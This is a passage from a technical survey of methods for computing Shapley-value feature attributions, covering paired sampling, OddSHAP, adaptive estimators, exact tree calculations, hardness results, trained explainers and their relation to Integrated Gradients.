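The two parts add up to v(S). If we swap a coalition for its complement, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same.

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value, and the proof is short. Take an element i and a coalition S that doesn't contain it. Let T be the complement of "S with i", so that T contains all the remaining elements. Then "T with i" is the complement of S. The even part has equal values at complements, so the marginal contribution of i to T is

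v_even(T with i) − v_even(T) = v_even(S) − v_even(S with i)

This is minus the marginal contribution of i to S. The sizes of S and T add up to d − 1, so the Shapley formula gives both coalitions the same weight and the two contributions cancel. Every coalition without i has such a partner, so the even part gives i a Shapley value of zero. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of its odd part.

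For F and G, the two parts are:

| Coalition and complement | Outputs of F | Outputs of G | Odd part at the larger coalition, F and G | Even part, F | Even part, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, abc | 0, 8 | 0, 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a, bc | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| b, ac | 0, 2 | 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| c, ab | 0, 2 | 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

F and G have the same Shapley values because they have the same odd part. The difference between "both needed" and "either one suffices" is entirely in the even part, which does not affect Shapley values.

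In a regression on unpaired coalitions, the even part acts as noise. If we sample the coalition {b} but not {a, c}, the output of 0 shifts b's score toward 0. If we sample {a, c} but not {b}, the output of 2 leaves 6 of the 8 points for b and shifts its score toward 6. When we sample both, the two effects balance at 3. Single addition and single removal use these same two calls to score b, and 3 is the average of their scores.

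The squared errors at a coalition and its complement add up to twice the squared error in the odd part plus twice the squared error in the even part. Fitting paired coalitions therefore amounts to two separate regressions, and only the odd one affects the scores. Adding every product of two elements to the regression improves only the even fit, which explains why *PolySHAP* had earlier found that, with paired sampling and enough calls, plain KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a regression that includes those products.

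A drawback of pairing is that half of the sampled coalitions are no longer chosen independently. For the linear model 2a + 3b + 3c, the output for a complement is always 8 minus the output for the coalition, so the second call in each pair adds no information. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although the unpaired versions of their method did worse on every dataset they tested.

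### OddSHAP and its benchmark

An estimator can ignore the even part if only the odd part matters. Ordinary products such as bc have both, so OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, builds its polynomial from different terms. The term for a group of elements equals 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Swapping a coalition for its complement changes the term's sign if the group has an odd number of members, but not otherwise. OddSHAP can therefore leave out every group with an even number of members.

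There are still far too many groups of three or five to include them all. OddSHAP fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs and uses it to find the odd-sized groups with the largest effects. It then runs a regression on these groups and the single elements, with one coefficient for every ten coalitions in the sample. With 10,000 coalitions, the regression has 1,000 coefficients, so if there are 100 elements, it can include 900 groups. If there are fewer than ten coalitions per element, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

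Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on 30 predictions for each of eight value functions, with about 100 coalitions per element. The Crime data had the largest input, with 101 elements and 11,126 sampled coalitions. For tabular data, they averaged each coalition's output over 50 baselines, so a naive implementation would take 556,300 model calls for each Crime prediction.

| Method | Average rank | Mean squared error on Crime, average | Mean squared error on Crime, median |
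|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.084 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 3.25 (four smallest inputs only) | not run | not run |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| MSR | 7.75 | 36 | 24 |

On the Crime data, permutation sampling's average squared error is about 21 times OddSHAP's. Since that error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, permutation sampling would need over 230,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP. RegressionMSR has a lower average error than Leverage SHAP but a higher median error, so Leverage SHAP was more accurate on a typical prediction but made some larger errors.

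Six of the eight value functions come from tree-based models, including all those with 30 or more elements. Researchers need the exact Shapley values to measure an estimator's error, and for large inputs they can usually calculate them only for trees. But RegressionMSR and OddSHAP both use trees themselves, which may give them an advantage. *PolySHAP* makes this point about RegressionMSR. On the two neural networks in the benchmark, a text classifier with 14 elements and an image classifier with 16, RegressionMSR had a lower average error than OddSHAP.

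Another method in the benchmark assumes no interactions among five or more elements. On one tree-based model with 30 elements, its average squared error was lower than OddSHAP's (6.4 × 10^−7 against 4.2 × 10^−6), but on the text classifier its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions of this size were mostly negligible in the trees but important in the neural networks. A ranking based mostly on trees is therefore weak evidence about large neural networks.

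### Choosing coalitions adaptively

All the estimators above except EASE fix their sampling rule before the first call and treat all coalitions of the same size alike, which can waste many calls. For example, the diabetes model uses only three of its ten columns, so its 1,024 coalitions have at most eight different outputs. A fixed rule keeps drawing coalitions that differ only in the seven unused columns.

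*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each coalition based on the previous results. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every coalition and estimates each prediction's uncertainty. It assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar outputs, and it learns from the data how much each element affects the output. If an element has no effect, the surrogate learns to predict the same output with or without it.

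After an initial set of calls, ShaplEIG calculates how much each candidate coalition is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It runs the model on the best candidate, updates the surrogate, and repeats. Because the Shapley values are weighted sums of the outputs, the expected reduction can be calculated with a formula instead of a simulation. In tests with 8 to 101 elements, ShaplEIG needed fewer evaluations than existing methods to reach the same accuracy when the budget was small.

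But choosing the coalitions takes a lot of computation. One run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. That may be acceptable when each value of v requires retraining a model, one of the uses Rundel and colleagues had in mind, but it makes little sense for a classifier that runs in a fraction of a second.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this overhead. The method selects coalitions in complementary pairs and models only the odd part of v, which halves the number of observations without changing the estimates for a given surrogate. It also relearns how much each element matters only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On the Crime data, with 2,048 evaluations, the overhead fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across 15 value functions, ShapleyOG's squared error ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times that of ShaplEIG, with an average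 ratio of 1.03, so it was almost as accurate on average.

Rundel and colleagues then compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods. Its average error over 14 value functions was the lowest at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. ShapleyOG sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, its strongest competitor, to reach the same accuracy.

Whether this saves time depends on how long the model takes to run. For the larger inputs, the approximate times are:

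| Evaluations | ShapleyOG's overhead | Model time at 0.01 seconds each | Model time at 0.1 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| 8,192 | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |

At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, the overhead takes longer than running the model, and OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor in the same total time, if a few thousand evaluations were enough. The choice depends on the time per evaluation after any parallel processing. If a graphics processor can evaluate a hundred altered images together in one second, the time per evaluation is 0.01 seconds, and OddSHAP is the better choice.

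ShapleyOG's advantage also varied with the input. It ranked first in almost every run with 64 or more elements. With 20 or fewer, it sometimes came second or third, and on a forest fire dataset with 13 elements its average rank was never better than 3.1. The researchers don't know which properties of a value function cause this variation. With so few elements, though, an analyst can often calculate the exact values. Thirteen elements have only 8,192 coalitions, which take less than 14 minutes to evaluate at 0.1 seconds each.

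### Accurate estimates of a badly chosen quantity

All of these methods take the value function v as given. Musco and Witter state this explicitly and note that the baseline can be one fixed input or many random ones. *PolySHAP* also applies to fixed baselines, random replacement and likely replacement. In benchmarks, researchers measure an estimator's error against the exact Shapley value for the v they chose, so a low error doesn't show whether v was a good choice. For example, with an all-black baseline, even a perfect estimator gives every black pixel a score of zero.

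The choice of baseline can easily matter more than the sampling error. After 100 random orders, the standard error of b's score in F is 0.3. Changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) moves the exact score from 3 to 0, a change ten times the standard error. Quadrupling the number of calls would halve the standard error to 0.15. The extra calls could instead be used to repeat the calculation with three other baselines, which would show how much the explanation depends on the baseline.

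## When can the model's structure or a trained explainer replace sampling?

Sampling methods need only the model's outputs. An analyst who also knows how the model calculates them can sometimes get exact Shapley values without any sampling. The simplest case is a linear model with coefficients β_i. Switching element i from its baseline value to its explicand value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other elements are. That amount is therefore its Baseline Shapley value:

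score of i = β_i (x_i − x'_i)

With ten elements, this takes ten subtractions and ten multiplications instead of 1,024 model calls. The interventional version replaces x'_i with the average of the baselines, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 result.

### Exact scores from the leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one element at each split and outputs the value stored at the leaf the input reaches. Every hybrid of explicand and baseline reaches exactly one leaf, so we can write the value function as a sum with one term per leaf, score the leaves separately, and add the scores.

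For a given leaf, only the elements that the tree tests on the way there matter. Each of them falls into one of four cases:

| Explicand's value leads to the leaf | Baseline's value leads to the leaf | What a hybrid needs to reach the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either value |
| Yes | No | The explicand's value |
| No | Yes | The baseline's value |
| No | No | No hybrid can reach it |

Suppose the leaf has the value t, p elements must have their explicand values, and n elements must have their baseline values. As we add elements in a random order, the input arrives at the leaf when the last of the p elements joins, provided none of the n elements has joined yet. It leaves again when the first of the n elements joins. Counting the orders in which a particular element causes the arrival or the departure gives its score from this leaf:

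each of the p elements: + t · (p − 1)! n! / (p + n)!

each of the n elements: − t · p! (n − 1)! / (p + n)!

All other elements score zero. If no hybrid can reach the leaf, everything scores zero.

The part of G that involves b and c is 6(b + c − bc), which is a tree with two splits. It tests b first and outputs 6 if b is 1. If b is 0, it tests c and outputs 6 if c is 1 and 0 otherwise. With the usual baseline of zeros and explicand of ones, the leaves give these scores:

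| Leaf | Value | Needs explicand's value | Needs baseline's value | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 6 | b | none | 6 | 0 |
| b = 0, c = 1 | 6 | c | b | −3 | 3 |
| b = 0, c = 0 | 0 | none | b and c | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 3 |

In F, the tree for 6bc has only one leaf with a nonzero value. That leaf is reached only when both b and c come from the explicand, so b and c each score 6 × 1!/2! = 3. In both models, the term 2a is a separate tree with one split, which gives input a a score of 2. Adding the trees' scores again gives 2 for a, 3 for b and 3 for c.

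The number of calculations depends on the size of the tree and hardly at all on the number of columns in the table. A tree with ten levels of splits has at most 1,024 leaves, and at most ten elements matter for each leaf. It therefore needs about 10,000 small calculations per baseline, even if the table has a thousand columns. An ensemble that sums 500 such trees needs about five million.

TreeSHAP, the shap package's algorithm for trees, also uses this structure. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), it typically computes interventional values, taking baselines from a finite dataset. We could get the same values by repeating the leaf calculation with each row of the dataset as the baseline and averaging the scores.

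### Models for which exact calculation is hard

Marzouk and colleagues studied when Shapley values can be calculated exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They found that this is possible for linear models, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees, with either the baseline or the interventional value function. This holds even if the baselines come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state links each element to the next. Hidden Markov models include finite datasets and independent elements as special cases, so the result is more general than TreeSHAP, which assumes a dataset, and the shap package's method for linear models, which assumes independence.

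Computing the conditional version is NP-hard for the same models when the data is a finite dataset. A polynomial-time method for it would also give one for thousands of other problems, and researchers have searched for such methods for decades without success. The leaf calculation fails here because the rows in a conditional average depend on the whole coalition, including elements the tree never tests on the way to the leaf.

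For ensembles that vote, even the baseline version is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of n switches meets all m conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". We build one tree for each condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra master switch is on, and add m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every condition holds and the master switch is on.

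If every switch is off in the baseline and on in the explicand, the coalitions cover all possible settings. Adding the master switch to a coalition raises the output by 1 if that setting solves the puzzle, and otherwise changes nothing. The master switch's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate it quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly.

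This difficulty comes only from the forest's final majority vote, so an analyst can often avoid it by choosing a different output. If the forest averages its trees' probabilities instead, the average is a sum, and computing the exact scores takes polynomial time.

Baseline Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks too. For networks with sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, the proof uses parliaments like those in Serrano's examples. Suppose three parties have 26 seats each, a fourth has 22, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two of the larger parties can pass a bill on their own, and one larger party can't pass it even with the fourth's help. The fourth party therefore never changes the result, although it has more than a fifth of the seats. With many parties, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a given party ever changes the result. A network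 can imitate the vote, and the party's Baseline Shapley value then shows whether it ever does.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) point out in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that calculating exact Shapley values is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron. Such a neuron is the same model as a logistic regression, so its log-odds are linear, and exact scores for the log-odds take one multiplication per element. But no known shortcut gives exact scores for the probability in every case, because the probability is the log-odds passed through a sigmoid curve.

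### What hardness means for approximation

These results are about exact answers for the hardest models of each type, so they don't imply that every network is hard to explain. For a network with ten input elements, an exact answer takes only 1,024 model calls.

They also do not rule out good estimates. If the output is a probability, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1. After 10,000 random orders, the standard error of each score is at most 0.01, whether the model is a tree or a neural network. For a fixed number of orders, the number of model calls grows only in proportion to the number of elements.

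Sampling can't distinguish a tiny score from zero. Suppose the puzzle has 100 switches and only one solution, in which 50 of them are on. The master switch's score is then about 10^−31, and sampling would almost certainly give an estimate of zero. That is correct for someone who wants scores to two decimal places, but it can't give an auditor proof that a model never uses an input. Marzouk and colleagues leave for future work a general theory of how well these values can be approximated.

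### Narrow networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* examines which feature of a neural network makes exact calculation hard. It uses binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or +1. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs match the corresponding weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold.

The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth (the number of layers) doesn't help. If the width (the number of neurons in a layer) is limited, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, though the exponent can grow with the width. If the thresholds are also small, which the paper treats as a form of sparsity, the calculation is efficient even for very deep networks with many inputs.

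The method converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables that together represent one large table of outputs. With W neurons in a layer and thresholds up to R, the conversion takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. Intuitively, width matters because if we read the input one element at a time, we would have to keep a running count for every neuron, and W neurons that each count to R have about R^W combinations of counts.

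With R = 5, ten neurons give about ten million combinations, while a hundred give about 8 × 10^69. Ordinary networks often have layers with hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the result is more useful for understanding why the problem is hard than for explaining such a network. It may be more useful for simple models such as decision trees and linear models, which also convert into tensor trains. Marzouk and colleagues prove that many processors working in parallel can then calculate the scores in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

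### Training a network to output Shapley values

An analyst with many predictions to explain from a large neural network can train a second network, the explainer. It takes an explicand as input and outputs all d scores at once.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains the explainer without exact Shapley values, which would take too much computation to calculate for thousands of inputs. It uses KernelSHAP's regression objective as the training loss instead. Each training step draws an input and a random coalition S, runs the model on the hybrid, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference between v(S) − v(none) and the sum of the explainer's scores for the elements in S. Among all complete sets of scores for an input, the exact Shapley values have the lowest average loss over coalitions. Incomplete scores can have an even lower loss, so the method also has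 to keep the scores complete. If it does, an explainer that is flexible enough and has enough data will learn to output the Shapley values.

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every input, while the explainer can apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. To make the scores complete, FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among them. If the explainer outputs 2, 3 and 2 for F, the scores sum to 7 instead of 8, so each rises by 1/3. Jethani and colleagues prove that whenever this correction changes the scores, it brings them closer overall to the Shapley values.

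In tests on census, news and bankruptcy data, with 12 to 96 elements, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model calls to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. Permutation sampling with reversed orders needed only 200 to 500. On a fourth dataset, FastSHAP's advantage was similar for three value functions, including one with a fixed baseline. In these tests, FastSHAP was therefore about as accurate as a modest amount of sampling, and much faster. But more model calls improve a sampler's estimate for a particular input, while FastSHAP's estimate is fixed once the explainer is trained.

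In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) applied the method to classifiers that split each image into 196 patches. They started the explainer from a network already trained to classify images, which was important for training it well. They also fine-tuned the classifier to handle missing patches, so the scores approximate conditional Shapley values. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, was about as accurate as KernelSHAP was with 120,000 model calls.

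They also proved a bound on the explainer's average error, which holds if its scores are complete:

average error ≤ √( 2H (L − L*) )

The error is the distance between the explainer's scores and the exact ones, L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For F, the exact scores of 2, 3 and 3 are off by 3 on four of the six coalitions, so L* is 4 × 9/6 = 6. An explainer that outputs 2, 4 and 2 has a loss of 40/6, or about 6.67. Since H is 1.5, the bound is √(3 × 0.67) = 1.41, which equals the actual error.

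In this example, even a perfect explainer would have a training loss of 6, because no set of scores can reproduce an interaction. An analyst who doesn't know L* therefore can't tell how much of the loss is the explainer's error.

### Learning from noisy estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an explainer more simply, by running a sampling method briefly on each training input and teaching the explainer to predict the rough estimates. For b in F, a single random order gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. The prediction that minimizes squared error against these estimates is their average, 3, which is b's exact Shapley value.

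Training an explainer on sampled estimates works as long as the estimates are right on average. Noise slows training but doesn't change what the explainer learns, whereas the explainer will reproduce any consistent bias. When Covert and colleagues used a sampling method with a known bias, the explainer's scores were poor.

On photographs with 196 patches, the explainer trained on KernelSHAP estimates from as few as 512 samples produced much more accurate scores than those estimates. In a comparison with equal computation, plain KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image. The explainer's training estimates used 2,257 samples per image, and training the explainer took computation equivalent to the remaining 183. The explainer had lower error at every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. At equal computation, it was about as accurate as FastSHAP.

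The method has limits. Very noisy estimates can make training fail, and an analyst can't easily tell in advance how many samples are enough.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs the same whether the analyst goes on to explain ten predictions or a million. To find the break-even point, we divide the training cost by the amount saved on each explanation. Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and KernelSHAP on two collections of photographs:

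| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |
| Images needed to break even | about 1,530 | about 135 |

On Imagenette, FastSHAP explains a thousand images in about two seconds, while KernelSHAP takes 18 hours. The break-even points for training FastSHAP assume KernelSHAP's default number of samples. If a tenth of the samples were enough, an analyst would have to explain about ten times as many images before training saved time. The two methods also replaced removed patches differently.

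*OperatorSHAP* makes a stricter comparison. It trains explainers for neural operators and gives the sampling methods just enough model calls to reach a similar error. The trained explainers needed fewer total model calls, including those used in training, only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the sampling method. A service that explains 200 predictions a day would reach the lower figure in 55 days and the upper one in about five years, and would have to train a new explainer whenever the model changed substantially. The paper concedes that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

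OperatorSHAP's explainer works on grids of any resolution, so the same experiments also show how accuracy depends on the number of elements when one explainer is used throughout. The table gives the error as a fraction of the size of the scores for an equation that describes simple fluid flow. KernelSHAP used 1,024 model calls for the two smaller grids and 2,048 for the largest.

| Elements | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP |
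|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 0.48 | 28 |

With 64 elements, sampling is more accurate than the trained explainer. With 1,024, KernelSHAP has barely enough calls to fit its regression, and its scores are useless. The explainer is also inaccurate at this size, with an error almost half the size of the scores, and its advantage is mostly speed. On another equation, with 256 elements, KernelSHAP took about 950 times as long to match the explainer on a test of how well the scores predict the model's outputs.

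### Checking the explainer on unfamiliar inputs

A sampling method runs the model on the input it is explaining, so its estimate reflects what the model does there, while a trained explainer relies on what it learned from other inputs. The guarantees for FastSHAP and ViT Shapley cover inputs like the training data, and the ViT Shapley bound limits only the average error, so the error on a rare input can be large even when the bound is small. Covert and colleagues found that their explainer also worked on images it had not seen in training, but these came from the same dataset. Inputs may differ much more when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender enters a new market.

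The output doesn't show when this happens, because the correction for completeness makes even bad scores add up to the right total. A large shortfall before the correction suggests that the scores are wrong, but wrong scores can also have a small shortfall or none. The incorrect scores of 2, 4 and 2 for F, for example, already add up to 8.

A more reliable check is to run permutation sampling on some of the same inputs, especially unusual ones, and compare the scores. Suppose an explainer gives b a score of 5 in F, and 100 random orders give 3 with a standard error of 0.3. The scores differ by more than six standard errors, so the explainer is almost certainly wrong about this input. Each check takes a few hundred calls, which adds little to the total computation if the analyst checks one explanation in a thousand.

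*OperatorSHAP* also uses a test that needs no reference scores. It draws random coalitions, predicts the output for each by adding the scores of the elements in it, and calculates R², the share of the variation in the outputs that these predictions explain. A low R² can be misleading because the exact Shapley values also predict badly when a model has strong interactions. For F, they have an R² of −0.5, which is worse than predicting the average output for every coalition. On a shallow-water model with 64 elements, OperatorSHAP's typical R² was only 0.57, although its scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the reference values. An analyst should therefore also calculate R² for a sampling estimate on the same input, and suspect the explainer only if its R² is clearly lower.

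## How do removal methods compare with gradient methods in theory and cost?

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each input element changes. For a neural network, backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes these slopes for all d elements in one backward pass. The forward and backward passes together take a few times as long as a model call, whether the input has ten elements or 150,000.

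### Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline

The simplest gradient score that uses a baseline is

score of i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

where ∂f/∂x_i is the slope of the output with respect to element i at the explicand.

The gradient score equals the single-removal score if the model is affine in each element, meaning that the output follows a straight line as one element changes and the others stay fixed. If we hold the other elements at their explicand values, the output is A + B·x_i, where A and B can depend on those values. Removing i lowers the output by (A + B·x_i) − (A + B·x'_i) = B(x_i − x'_i). The slope is B, so the gradient score is also B(x_i − x'_i).

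F and G are both affine in each element, so their slopes at (1, 1, 1) equal the single-removal scores: 2, 6 and 6 for F, and 2, 0 and 0 for G. The gradient scores therefore have the same failures, totaling 14 for F and 2 for G instead of 8. The slopes at the baseline equal the single-addition scores.

The two methods can give different scores when the function is nonlinear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an explicand of 2, single removal gives x a score of 1. The gradient score is 0 because the slope at 2 is zero, although x accounts for the whole output. The gradient score can also be too large. For x² with a baseline of 0 and an explicand of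 1, it is 2, but the output rises by only 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in the same paper, avoids the problem by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the explicand:

score of i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input difference of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

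For F, the slope with respect to b is 6c. Every element equals α on the line, so the slope rises steadily from 0 to 6 and averages 3. For G, the slope is 6(1 − c), which falls from 6 to 0 and also averages 3. The scores are 2, 3 and 3 for both models, the same as the Shapley values.

The scores are complete because of the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all elements, of the element's slope times its difference from the baseline. Adding up each element's contribution to this rate along the whole line gives its score, so the scores sum to the total change in output, f(x) − f(x').

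### Cutting each element into small steps

The Baseline Shapley value moves each element from its baseline value to its explicand value in a single jump. Sundararajan and Najmi derive Integrated Gradients by dividing each jump into m equal steps. They treat each step as a separate element, calculate Shapley values for all d × m steps, and add up the scores of the steps for each original element.

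The model 6bc², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1), shows what happens. With one step each, b and c score 3. With two steps each, c can be at 0, 0.5 or 1 when b takes a step, and in a random order these are equally likely. The average of c² is then (0 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.417, so b scores 6 × 0.417 = 2.5. The same calculation for m steps gives b a score of 2 + 1/m:

| Steps per element, m | Score for b | Score for c |
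|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 3.99 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 2 | 4 |

With many small steps in random order, all the elements advance at almost the same rate, so the input stays close to the straight line. Each step changes the output by roughly the slope times the size of the step. If the model is smooth, the sum of these changes for each element approaches its Integrated Gradients score as the steps shrink. This limit is the Aumann-Shapley value, a way of sharing costs that Shapley and the economist Robert Aumann published in 1974.

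Integrated Gradients is therefore a kind of Shapley value, but not an estimate of the Baseline Shapley value. For 6bc², using more points along the line brings its scores closer to 2 and 4, while the Baseline Shapley values are 3 and 3.

### Models on which the two methods agree

The two methods always agree on multilinear models, such as F and G. A multilinear model is a sum of products in which no element appears more than once in the same product. We can rewrite any such model as a constant plus products of the differences x_i − x'_i. At a fraction α of the way along the line, a product of k differences equals α^k times its final value. Each of its k elements therefore gets the final value times the average of α^(k−1), which is 1/k, the same equal split of dividends that defines the Shapley value.

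Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove the result for products in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. They also show that the methods agree on any sum of smooth functions, however curved, that each depend on one element, because they then credit each element with the change in its own function.

When an element appears in a product more than once, Integrated Gradients splits the credit in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example x1^100 · x2, with a baseline of zeros and both elements equal to 2. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x1, while Baseline Shapley gives half to each element. They consider the equal split naive because the calculation multiplies by x1 a hundred times and by x2 once.

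However, the exponents depend on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose c in 6bc² is the side length of a square plot of land. If the table listed the plot's area u instead, the same model would be 6bu, and the Integrated Gradients scores would change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3, even though the predictions would not change. The Baseline Shapley scores are 3 and 3 either way, because the method uses only the baseline and explicand values, not the values between them. Economists call this invariance ordinality.

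### Two disagreements

Two more models show the methods disagreeing, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (5, 1):

| Model | Change in output | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)³ | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| min(x1, x2) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first model, both slopes equal 3(x1 + x2)², which is 108α² on the line and averages 36. Multiplying by the differences of 5 and 1 gives 180 and 36. For Baseline Shapley, x1 adds 125 if it comes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it comes second, which averages 170. x2 adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, which averages 46.

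In the second model, x2 is the smaller element everywhere on the line, so the output rises with x2 and ignores x1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x2 all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 until both elements have arrived, so each gets 1 point in one of the two orders and scores 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, which does not follow from their definition.)

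Setting either x1 or x2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the Integrated Gradients scores don't show this effect for x1 at all. It is still reasonable to credit only x2, because it is the smaller input and so determines the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

The minimum also shows that Integrated Gradients can be unstable. Its scores are 0 and 1 at (1.1, 1) but 0.9 and 0 at (0.9, 1), so a small change in x1 moves almost all the credit from x2 to x1. The Baseline Shapley scores change only from 0.5 each to 0.45 each. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients is undefined, because the minimum has a kink at every point on the line from the baseline and so has no gradient there. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common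 class of functions for which the scores can be this sensitive to the input.

### The axioms that separate the methods

Both methods satisfy most of the usual axioms, so those axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) prove in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that both satisfy eight axioms, including completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance.

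In each of the two disagreements above, only one method satisfies the relevant axiom. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the elements' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³, with values in the ratio 5 to 1, the Integrated Gradients scores are also in that ratio, but the Baseline Shapley scores are in the ratio 3.7 to 1. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, the axiom behind its uniqueness result, but Integrated Gradients does not. The minimum never falls as x1 rises, so demand monotonicity requires that x1's score not fall either, but raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its Integrated Gradients score from 0.9 to 0.

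Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain proportionality with an investment whose return depends only on the total dollars invested. Each investor should then get a payout in proportion to the dollars they put in. They concede that the axiom makes less obvious sense for machine learning, where the inputs are often different kinds of things, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, that wouldn't normally be added together.

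The uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the explicand, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (two models with the same outputs get the same scores). They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method. Their first claim relied on a theorem from economics that assumes costs never fall as demand rises and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds here, because a neural network's output can fall as an input rises and attributions can be negative. A method that uses a path that doubles back on itself, which the theorem excludes, also satisfies all four axioms.

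Under an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, no element may have a negative score if the output never falls as elements move toward their explicand values. A method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy must be an average over paths that never double back. Integrated Gradients uses one such path, the straight line. Baseline Shapley averages over d! paths that each change one element at a time.

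The second claim also failed, because other researchers found symmetric paths that follow the straight line only when two elements have matching values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out these paths by also requiring affine scale invariance. With that requirement, Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. They prove separately that it is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

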